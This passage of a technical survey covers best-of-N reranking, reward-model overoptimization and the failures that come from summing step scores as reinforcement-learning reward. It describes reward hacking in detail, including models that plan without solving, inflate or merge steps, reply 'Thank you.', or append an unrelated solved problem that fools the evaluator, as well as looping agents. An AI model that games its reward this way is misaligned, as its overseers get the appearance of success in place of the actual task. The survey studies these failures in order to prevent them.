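with the last term equal to 0 where the episode ends. Suppose an overseer rates "go" and "finish" 1 and the other two actions 0, and the agent maximizes these ratings alone. The equivalent rewards are 0.1 for "go", 1 for "finish" and −0.9 for each of the others. Ordinary reinforcement learning on those rewards, with γ = 0.9, gives the same action values and the same plan. Optimizing one step at a time therefore doesn't by itself rule out any pattern of behaviour. Its safety depends on where the scores come from.

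The two methods still respond differently to errors. Suppose a fault adds 5 to the score of "back" in state B. A one-step agent in B will choose "back", but its choice in A stays the same because it depends only on the scores in A. If the same 5 points appear in the reward for an ordinary agent, they raise the value of B and of every action that leads there, so the agent has a reason to seek out B from anywhere in the environment. The equivalence holds for a fixed set of scores, but fails once the agent can reach or create states in which the scoring is wrong.

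Whether overseers can stay independent of the agent's plans is still disputed. To approve the first step of a long plan, an overseer may have to imagine the later steps in some detail. If those steps contain something persuasive and misleading, imagining them might mislead the overseer almost as much as seeing them. An overseer who imagines less may avoid the manipulation but may also miss why an unusual first step is worthwhile. Defenders of approval reply that the overseer can be more capable than the agent (for instance, a group of people assisted by other models) and can often recognize a sensible step without predicting everything that follows. Experiments so far cannot settle this because their plans are short enough for an overseer to understand completely.

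## Reranking finished candidates

One-step selection requires a forecast of what each action will lead to. Reranking needs no forecast because the generator finishes every candidate before the evaluator scores it. The evaluator compares only complete answers to the same question, whereas in a tree search it has to compare half-written proofs with nearly finished ones.

The candidates also come from a fixed generator, so developers can sample from it, label the samples and train the evaluator on the kind of text it will rank. A good generator can make up for a simple selection rule. *LeFlow* (Huang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated control tasks, reranking plans from a learned generator succeeded more often than iterative search with the same model of the environment.

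### How far selection can move from the generator

Suppose each answer from the generator has probability p of misleading the evaluator. Best-of-N can return a misleading answer only if at least one of the N candidates is misleading, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, at most Np. If one answer in 10,000 is misleading, best-of-16 will return a misleading one at most 0.16% of the time. Sriraman and Block (2026) base their analysis in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* on this limit: best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it was before. By contrast, choosing among 16 options at each of ten steps can make an output up to 16¹⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely.

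The usual measure of the overall shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the generator's distribution over outputs and π_N is the distribution after selection, then

KL(π_N ‖ π) = E[log(π_N(y) / π(y))]

where the average is over outputs y from π_N. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same. For best-of-N the standard expression is

log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive it, let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given one. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of N it has density N·uᴺ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the expression. The result is exact when ties never occur, which requires each output to have negligible probability.

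Otherwise the expression is an upper bound. If a generator has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the best of 16 is almost always the higher-scoring one. The true divergence is then about log 2, or 0.69, while the expression gives 1.84. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a closer estimate for such cases.

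KL grows slowly, from 1.84 at N = 16 to 8.01 at N = 8,192. This can make a large N look safer than it is, because KL averages a logarithm and rare outputs barely affect it. With 8,192 candidates, an output that the generator produces once in 8,192 tries has a 63% chance of being among them. If the evaluator badly overrates that output, reranking selects it.

### The optimizer's curse

Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours candidates whose errors happen to be positive, so the winner's score overestimates its quality on average. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates the item's value.

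Suppose true quality and error are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the top score among 16 candidates averages 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score, and the winner's true quality averages about 1.25.

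| N | KL | Average top score | Winner's true quality | With a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 3.25 |

Selection improves quality at every N in this table, but the top score is twice the selected candidate's actual quality. Halving every score would correct the overestimate without changing the ranking.

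The ranking needs correcting when some candidates are harder to judge than others. If one answer has a score of 2.5 and an error with a standard deviation of 2, and another has a score of 2 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, their expected qualities are 2.5 / (1 + 2²) = 0.5 and 2 / (1 + 0.5²) = 1.6. Best-of-N picks the first because its score is higher, even though the second has the higher expected quality.

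### When very high scores stop meaning quality

Large errors are extremely rare under the normal distribution but less so under many others, where a very high score may be only weak evidence of quality. Suppose half of all answers are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0), and the evaluator's score is the quality plus an independent error. A good answer needs an error of 9 to score 10, and a bad one needs an error of 10. The table gives the chance that an answer with a very high score is good, for three error distributions.

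| Error distribution | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | over 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 60% | 51% |

With heavy tails, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so the score no longer separates good answers from bad. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the general pattern in *Whether or Where?* for quality that has an upper and a lower limit. As N grows, best-of-N approaches the best possible quality under normal errors, levels off under Laplace errors, and falls back to the generator's average under heavy-tailed errors. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality visibly declined under very heavy tails. With 30 degrees of freedom, the decline was too slow to appear, although in theory it must eventually happen.

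In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had earlier found a similar divide for training with a KL penalty. Loosening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true utility if errors have light tails, but if the tails are heavy, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward and are no more useful than the original model. The researchers also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but warn that later sources of reward may differ.

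Even normally distributed errors can cause trouble if they are larger for bad answers. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 3 for bad ones. An answer that scores 2 has a 69% chance of being good. An answer that scores 6 is almost certainly bad, because a good answer would need an error five standard deviations above average to score that high, while a bad one would need only two. In simulations of this kind, Gui and colleagues found that best-of-N could do worse than choosing at random. One of the failing evaluators still ordered 83% of pairs correctly. Accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy among the few highest-scoring answers.

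### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements. They let a fixed "gold" evaluator stand in for human judgement, trained other evaluators on its preferences, and optimized against those. The learned score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold score:

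best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast it erodes, and both depend on the evaluator and the method. Reinforcement learning used more KL than best-of-N both to reach its peak and to fall from it, so equal KL does not mean equal optimization across the two methods. Reranking also cannot reach as high a KL in practice, because a KL of 30 would take about 29 trillion candidates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate evaluator.

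The 2022 work left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold evaluator of 70 billion parameters and learned evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the learned evaluators on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates each. The best gain at any N grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest evaluator, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained only 80.3%. Returns to data are therefore very small at the high end, since increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

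Their theory explains why neither data nor candidates can replace the other. In a model where answer quality is normal with standard deviation σ, the gain over the generator is at most

σ√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once KL exceeds the logarithmic term, further selection cannot raise the bound. Since KL for best-of-N is close to log N − 1, this suggests letting N grow about in proportion to M. The pattern survived when noise reversed a third of the labels, and when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N with a softer weighting by score. Whether it holds for human preferences is untested, because another model supplied all the labels.

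### Coverage and pessimism

A reranker also depends on what the generator can produce. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express this as coverage. For a better policy π* that one would like to match, coverage is

C = E[π*(y) / π(y)]

averaged over answers y from π*. If the generator is right one time in ten and π* is the same generator restricted to right answers, every ratio is 10 and C is 10. A larger C means that good answers are rarer and that N has to be larger.

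Let ε² be the evaluator's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs, with quality between 0 and 1. Once N is large enough relative to C, the shortfall of best-of-N against π* is, up to a constant factor, at most

C · log(1/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a good one. The second grows because selection can make any output up to N times as likely, so the mean squared error on selected answers can be as high as N times ε². With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.04 at N = 16 and 0.32 at N = 1,024. At N = 10,000 it reaches 1, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

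Even with the best N, best-of-N has a worst-case shortfall of order ε^(2/3), where ε is the evaluator's error, while other methods can achieve order ε. If the evaluator's error fell by a factor of 1,000, the worst-case shortfall for best-of-N would fall by a factor of only 100. The difficulty is that N controls both the search for good answers and the exposure to the evaluator's mistakes.

Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It draws N candidates and gives each the weight

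max(0, (score − λ) / β)

where λ makes the average weight 1. It then accepts or rejects candidates at random in line with their weights. Take four candidates with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. With β = 0.1 all the weight goes to the top one, as in best-of-N. With β = 0.2 the top two get 75% and 25%, and with β = 0.5 all four have some chance. A larger β caps how much more likely any output can become, and that cap stays in place however many candidates one draws.

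The experiments compared this method with best-of-N at N = 8,192. The figures below are changes in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, relative to the generator, Phi-3-Mini.

| Evaluator | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

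Pessimism helped the weakest evaluator a lot and made little difference to the two strongest. The comparison is also biased towards pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β but left N at 8,192. They suspect that the gaps are small because answers here are either right or wrong. Good answers are then all equally underrepresented, as in the example above, and a well-chosen N is already close to optimal. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as N grows, but improves steadily under a different pessimistic rule.

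Sriraman and Block argue that best-of-N is not inferior in general. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats a fresh one from the generator, and prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two results are compatible because a disastrous answer lowers win rate no more than a slightly disappointing one that also loses, whereas average quality reflects how bad the answer is. A developer who worries about rare disasters therefore has more reason to use pessimism than one who wants to win most comparisons.

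Too large an N still does harm under win rate, and Sriraman and Block offer a simpler remedy. They draw N candidates and return a random one from the top N/M. If M = 16 and N = 1,600, they return one of the top 100. M still needs tuning, but at M = 16 no answer becomes much more than 16 times as likely, however large N gets.

### Finding the peak

If answers of known quality are available, the best N can be estimated directly. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, takes a sample of scores with their true qualities and solves for the point where further selection stops helping. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). In one test, they built an evaluator that was exactly right except on the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection gave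 about 10% higher quality than always taking the top score.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality, as the number of candidates N grows, either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose answers are good if they score between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and bad otherwise. The chance that the top-scoring answer is good is 49% with one candidate, 92% with eight, 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000, so it turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove a safer statement, that the curve of true quality over N has no more turns than the curve of average quality against score rank. If average quality has a single peak across score ranks, true quality therefore has at most one peak as N grows.

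They also measured how often real evaluators fail in this way. For 13 learned evaluators on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt, they checked whether the highest-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. This happened in six of the 65 combinations, all on the programming task MBPP+. Correctness there with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at N = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three other evaluators reduced correctness from the start, including Nemotron-340B, which reduced it by 7.6 points despite its size.

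Limiting N according to a separate set of labelled answers gained about 9 points in those six cases and under 1 point on average over all 65. Ordinary pairwise accuracy predicted the failures about as well as the check on top scores did. Reranking 32 candidates was safe for most of these evaluators, but the measurements don't rule out a decline at larger N.

### Turning step scores into one score

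Reranking with step scores requires a rule for combining them. Here are two solutions to the same problem under four common rules.

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Last step | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct, so candidate B is better. If each score is instead a forecast of final success, only the last score matters, so candidate A, which started badly and recovered, is better.

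The minimum approximates the product when one step scores far lower than the rest, but it doesn't penalize length. Twenty steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.36 and five have a product of 0.77, while the minimum is 0.95 in both cases. An average corresponds to neither meaning and can hide a fatal mistake, since 19 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.01 average 0.94. Advantages should be summed. In a deterministic task with a reward only at the end, they add up to the last value minus the first. The first value is the same for all candidates, so the sum ranks them by their last value.

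Several experiments support this matching. Zhang and colleagues found that ranking by the last step's score works best for evaluators trained on rollouts, while the product or minimum of the step scores works best for those trained on human or language-model judgements of correctness. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last step's score did poorly for evaluators trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues and much better for those trained on labels in the style of *Math-Shepherd*. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator on soft rollout labels and got better results from the last step's score than from the minimum or product. Using only that score, their evaluator also beat one trained only on whole answers. They suggest that learning to score steps gave the evaluator better internal representations.

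*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) also finds that the minimum and product work poorly with rollout labels, but it reports good results from the maximum. The definition of value gives no reason to use the maximum, since a solution can look promising and then go wrong. The maximum may have worked because this evaluator's high scores were more reliable than its low ones.

The choice of rule can also matter very little. With eight candidates, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports average accuracies of 40.7% for the last step and 40.6% for the product with one generator, 24.7% and 23.7% with another, and 42.1% for both with a third. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which scores reasoning about images, uses the geometric mean, a product adjusted for length, and found that its improvements largely held under other rules. Trying several rules takes little compute because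 the step scores stay the same, and *StrictPRMBench* (2026) proposes auditing the rule this way, separately from the evaluator. A good result in such an audit applies only to ranking, and training a policy on the same step scores may still work badly.

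## Adding scores up as reward

Unlike reranking, which leaves the generator unchanged, reinforcement learning changes the policy. It adds up the scores an agent collects over an episode and makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. This works when each score evaluates only its own step. If the scores also include estimates of what comes later, the sum counts the same later outcomes several times.

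### A forecast paid at every step

Suppose a developer trains an agent on the running example and, in place of the task's reward, pays it the optimal action value of every action it takes. These values contain no errors. From B, "finish" pays 1 and ends the episode. "Back" pays 0.81, and "go" then pays 0.9 and returns the agent to B. With γ = 0.9, shuttling between the two states for ever is worth

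(0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 8.5

so the agent never finishes. The 0.81 for "back" stood for a reward that the agent could still collect later. It receives the forecast again and again and never the reward itself.

Summing the scores gives the wrong return even when every forecast is correct. Suppose an agent earns a single reward of 1 after T steps, and the score at each step t is the correct forecast γᵀ⁻ᵗ. The discounted sum of the scores is then (T + 1)γᵀ, but the true return is γᵀ. With γ = 0.9, the sum is 1 if the reward comes immediately and about 3.9 if it comes after eight or nine steps. An agent rewarded this way would delay finishing even if it were forced to finish eventually.

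### Checking for loops that pay

If a sequence of k actions returns the agent to its starting state and the discounted sum of their scores is L, repeating the loop forever is worth L / (1 − γᵏ). If this exceeds what the agent can get by leaving, the optimal policy stays in the loop. Without discounting, any positive L is enough, because the total grows without limit. Before adding up an evaluator's scores, one should therefore check whether any loop has a positive total.

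The table shows this test applied to the loop "back, go" from state B. In this example, an overseer gives 1 to "go" and "finish" and 0 to the other actions, while a judge of correctness gives 1 to every action because none of them breaks a rule.

| Score added up as reward | Finishing from B | Looping for ever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | finishes |
| Optimal action value | 1 | 8.5 | loops |
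| Optimal advantage | 0 | −1 | finishes |
| Approval | 1 | 4.7 | loops |
| Step correctness | 1 | 10 | loops |

A loop with a positive total is a problem in tasks that are supposed to end. If the task is instead to keep a robot walking, repeating the same stride is the right behaviour. Potential-based shaping is constructed so that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from it (Wiewiora, 2003).

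A language model never returns to an earlier state, because every step makes the text longer. The equivalent of a loop is a step that contributes nothing to the solution but still gets a positive score, such as restating the question or announcing what comes next. If such steps are always available, the model can keep adding them until it reaches the length limit.

### A bicycle and a soccer robot

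Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. For balancing, they punished the agent when the bicycle fell over and gave no other reward. Randløv (1998), in the Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, reports that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance. Training stopped once it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. Under this reward, riding in circles earns a total of 0, the same as riding straight ahead.

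Reaching a distant goal by trial and error is much harder, so the researchers also rewarded the agent for riding towards it. At first they did not penalize riding away, so the agent rode in circles, collecting reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal. An equal penalty for riding away would have cancelled that reward over each lap.

Ng and colleagues describe a similar case in their 1999 paper on shaping. Developers of a soccer-playing robot rewarded it for touching the ball, because good players often have possession. The robot learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as many times as possible. In both cases the score measured exactly what its designers had specified, so measuring progress or contact more accurately would not have changed the behavior.

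### Human trainers who reward generously

People who train an agent through feedback can create loops that collect positive reward, even without writing a reward formula. In W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER framework, a person watches an agent and gives it positive or negative feedback. The system learns to predict this feedback and takes the action with the highest predicted value, which is one-step selection.

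Knox and Stone (2014) studied agents that look further ahead and maximize the discounted sum of predicted human reward. In six experiments, they tested how performance depends on the discount factor, on how positive the trainers' rewards are, and on whether the task ends at the goal. Trainers tended to give more positive reward than negative. In tasks that end at a goal, this produced what Knox and Stone call "positive circuits", loops that an agent with a high discount factor prefers to reaching the goal. They therefore recommend short-sighted learning for such tasks.

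The running example shows how little generosity this takes. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for "go" and "finish" and 0.2 for "stay" and "back", perhaps to encourage a struggling agent. The trainer has ranked every action correctly, and a one-step agent follows the best plan. For an agent that adds up the feedback, finishing from B is worth 1, while the loop "back, go" is worth

(0.2 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

This exceeds 1 as soon as γ is above about 0.52. At γ = 0.9 it is 5.8.

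A natural explanation for the success of short-sighted learning is that the trainer's praise already takes the future into account. A trainer who praises "go" presumably does so because it leads to B, where the reward is. The praise is therefore more like an action value or approval than a reward, and maximizing it one step at a time uses the trainer's judgement only once.

Knox and Stone found another remedy, removing the end of the episode. If "finish" sends the agent back to A to start again, the agent can keep earning praise after finishing. In the example above, repeating "go" and "finish" for ever is worth 10, more than the 5.8 for going back and forth. Converting simple tasks in this way reduced the problem and in some cases removed it. It also allowed their VI-TAMER to become the first algorithm to learn successfully from human reward over a long horizon, and Knox and Stone report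 that looking ahead helped agents learn the task at a higher level. However, the remedy works only if the intended loop earns more reward than any other. If a trainer praised "back" as warmly as "finish", the agent would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

### A good reranker that fails as a reward

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) provides a modern test using an evaluator of reasoning steps. The researchers trained it on the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues and first checked it as a reranker of generated answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a single answer from the generator was right 42.4% of the time. Taking the most common of 1,024 answers raised this to 57.4%, and using the evaluator to choose among them raised it to 62.6%. The evaluator also scored 57.5 at locating errors on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the best earlier evaluator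 in that benchmark's report.

They then used the same evaluator to train language models on about 8,000 problems, with eight solutions per problem in each round. When the models maximized the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at step 25. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 39.5% |
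| Check of the final answer | 48.3% |
| Sum of step scores | about 30% at step 80 |
| Minimum of step scores | 49.3% |
| Minimum of step scores, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Adding the answer checks to the sum did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many steps as training with answer checks alone.

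The last row's five-point lead over answer checks alone is less secure than it looks, because Cheng and colleagues report the best saved version of each model and almost all of the lead comes from one competition, AMC23, where the scores were 82.5% and 60.0%. On the other four sets, the two methods differ by about three points at most, and each leads on some. The collapse under summation is much larger than the gap between these two methods.

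### How the minimum changes the credit

The return at step t normally adds up all scores from t onward. Cheng and colleagues instead find the worst step w, the one with the lowest score, and define the return as

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, since each helped bring the solution to that point. Steps after the worst one get nothing.

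Standard training software adds up rewards, so they transform the scores first and leave the rest of the program as it is. Each score r is replaced by

r* = r · exp(−r/T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all n steps and T is a temperature. The lowest score receives the largest weight. As T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its score and all others become 0, so that adding up the transformed scores gives exactly the return above. In most runs T was 0.1.

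A solution from the training runs shows the difference. The task was to rotate a complex number about a point. The first three steps only plan the solution, and the evaluator gave negative scores to the wrong steps. The last column uses T = 1, and both returns omit discounting and the usual baseline subtraction.

| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Transformed sum from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
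| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Step 9 is the last step, so its sum is its own score, −0.32. Summing the scores strongly reinforces the planning steps and discourages most of the steps that try to solve the problem. A model trained on many such examples learns to plan without solving. The transformed scores discourage every step, much as a failed answer check would, and discourage the first wrong step most.

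The minimum also keeps returns within the range of a single score, whereas 20 steps at 0.9 add up to 18. The first step's return is 2.54 under the sum and −0.14 under the minimum, so the rules differ in the size of the updates as well as their direction, which makes it harder to tell what caused the collapse. Dividing the sum by the number of steps would be a useful control. The exact minimum does not seem to be essential. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 45.6% with T = 0.1 and 42.8% with either T = 0.01 or T = 1, compared with 38.6% for the starting model.

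### The hacks that remained

Taking the minimum removes the incentive to pad, because an extra step can never raise it. But a model can still gain by stopping before the difficult part, since leaving out steps never lowers the minimum. In the solution above, the minimum is 0.75 for the three planning steps alone and −0.70 for the full attempt.

Cheng and colleagues saw an extreme form of this when step scores were the only reward. Models eventually replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. In the main run this began at step 270, and it happened in every experiment without answer checks. They attribute it to the evaluator scoring each step from the preceding text, with no information about whether anything will follow. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error and could precede a good solution. Checking the final answers of about 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough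 to keep training stable.

Another hack came from the baseline, the average that training subtracts from rewards to reduce noise. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average score per step at every step. Solutions with more steps therefore lost more in total, so the model learned to avoid the blank lines that separated steps, which put its whole answer into one step. They removed this bias by computing the baseline over tokens, the units of text that a model writes, and dividing by the maximum permitted length.

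A run that combined answer checks with doubled step scores collapsed differently. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive responses passed the answer check. Within five updates, the model was repeating itself and accuracy had fallen sharply. Giving such responses a reward of 0 did not help much, because the model shifted to forms of repetition that the detector missed, such as saying the same thing in different words.

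### Splitting steps and merging them

Averaging looks like a simple way to stop a model from profiting by length. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested a reward of this kind. Their evaluator explains its judgement of each step in writing and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. If it marks k of n steps as correct and the verdict is y, either 0 or 1, the reward is

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

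A model can raise k/n, the share of correct steps, without correcting any errors. If two of ten steps are wrong, k/n is 80%. Splitting easy calculations to add 30 correct steps raises it to 95%. The models learned this step inflation. One problem took 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270, with simple additions spread over several lines. Of the four reward formulas Rahman and colleagues compared, k/n gave the lowest accuracy.

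Another formula had the opposite effect. Each step earned +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps, and the text in a step received credit for that step and all later ones. Ignoring normalization, ten correct steps earn 1.0, 0.9 and so on down to 0.1, an average of 0.55, while a single correct step earns 1 for all of its text. Models therefore collapsed their solutions into one step. The evaluator made this easier because it typically marked the first part of the merged step as correct.

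Both formulas divide by the number of steps, but one led to more steps and the other to fewer, so dividing by length doesn't reliably prevent training from pushing the number of steps up or down. A developer has to work out how the reward changes when a model splits a step, merges two steps or stops early.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step scores

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned mathematics mainly from rule-based checks of final answers. As Cheng and colleagues note, its developers classed process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt. The DeepSeek-R1 report gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned evaluator leads to reward hacking,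 and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process. The developers still considered such evaluators good at reranking answers and helpful in guided search, but found the benefit small compared with the extra computation needed during large-scale training.

The developers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and uses a learned value model to decide which to pursue. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, so they limited the number of branches. This made the search manageable but could trap the model in poor solutions. Every step also depended on the value model, which was difficult to train. They concluded that search could improve answers from a finished model, but they could not get a model to keep improving by training on its own searches.

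The report does not isolate summation as a cause, so it can't show whether combining the scores differently would have made the method work. Later experiments by Cheng and colleagues partly support its warning. Replacing the sum with a minimum delayed hacking from step 25 to step 270, but training on step scores alone still ended in hacking.

### Faulty sums and faulty scorers

To find the cause of a failure, one can ask whether it would survive if every score were accurate by its own definition.

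| Behaviour | Would accurate scores prevent it? | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rides in circles | No | Adding up payments for progress with no charge for moving away |
| Model plans without solving | No, the plans can be correct | Adding up step scores |
| Model splits easy steps | No, the extra steps are correct | Averaging over steps |
| Model replies "Thank you." | No, the reply contains no error | Correctness does not measure completeness |
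| Model appends a different, solved problem | Yes | Evaluator judges the wrong problem |

The last case, from Rahman and colleagues, involved no summation over steps, since the reward was a single verdict on the whole response. Models learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated one that they could solve. The evaluator judged the added problem and gave full marks. With two of the evaluators, the average reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. Requiring exactly one final answer and no text after it prevented this.

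Some failures have both causes. Rahman and colleagues also tried a rule that uses step judgements to decide which parts of a solution should receive credit. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer, and the evaluator found fewer of the errors in them. The rule created the incentive to write more, and the evaluator's poor judgement of long solutions strengthened it. Either more accurate scores or a penalty on length would have reduced the problem.

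Summing scores does not always lead to collapse, either. The step-by-step training in *Math-Shepherd* raised accuracy on school mathematics by about six points. A short solution offers fewer chances to collect extra scores, and training may stop before the model finds a way to exploit the reward. A successful run therefore shows that the model did not exploit the reward in that setting, but the reward may still be exploitable.

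### Step scores that have worked in training

Rahman and colleagues got their best results by using step judgements without adding them up. In their simplest method, the evaluator checks every step, but the model receives only the final verdict as a single reward. With the format rules, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. On the three benchmarks where they compared formulas, the rule that assigns credit to parts of a solution did better still, at 44.0% compared with 41.1% for the simplest method. This rule uses the step judgements to limit where the verdict applies, so that wrong steps in successful solutions get no credit and correct steps in failed ones get no blame.

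Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, do add up step scores, but in a form where the forecasts cancel. Each score represents the step's reward plus the change in value, so the sum up to step t is

r₀ + … + rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(s₀)

The total includes the future only once, through the value of the latest state. Training compares this total with the totals of other solutions to the same problem at the same step, and adds an answer check. If only one solution is long enough to reach a given step, its step score there has no effect, so length alone isn't rewarded. Wu and colleagues report 12.9% higher test accuracy than with answer checks alone, along with shorter responses. They compute the scores by comparing the probabilities of the model being trained with those of its starting version.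 The scores are therefore 0 at first, so the initial information about what is correct has to come from the answer checks.

A 2026 method trains the evaluator and the policy together. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, start from solutions written by an expert and look for a reward that would explain them, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. In their model, the weight of a solution is proportional to

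exp(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ)

The scores are designed to be summed, unlike judgements of correctness or forecasts of success. The evaluator learns to score expert solutions above the policy's own attempts, and the policy then learns from the new scores. If the policy finds a worthless pattern that scores highly, the evaluator can learn from those attempts to lower the score, unless it has been frozen.

To limit reward hacking through length, Wu and colleagues still use each solution's average score instead of the sum when they update the evaluator. They also use answer checks to weight the policy's attempts. With Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B as starting models, the method outperformed earlier process reward models on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks. These are small models. An evaluator that keeps changing is also harder to audit than a fixed one, because a loop that earns no reward today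 may earn some after the next update.

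## Shaping with differences of a score

An agent that receives the evaluator's forecast as reward at every step can increase its total reward by never finishing. Potential-based shaping removes this gain by subtracting the forecast for the state the agent leaves. With the evaluator's score for a state as the potential Φ, the reward for a step from s to s′ is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where r is the original reward and γ is the discount factor.

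### The theorem and its proof

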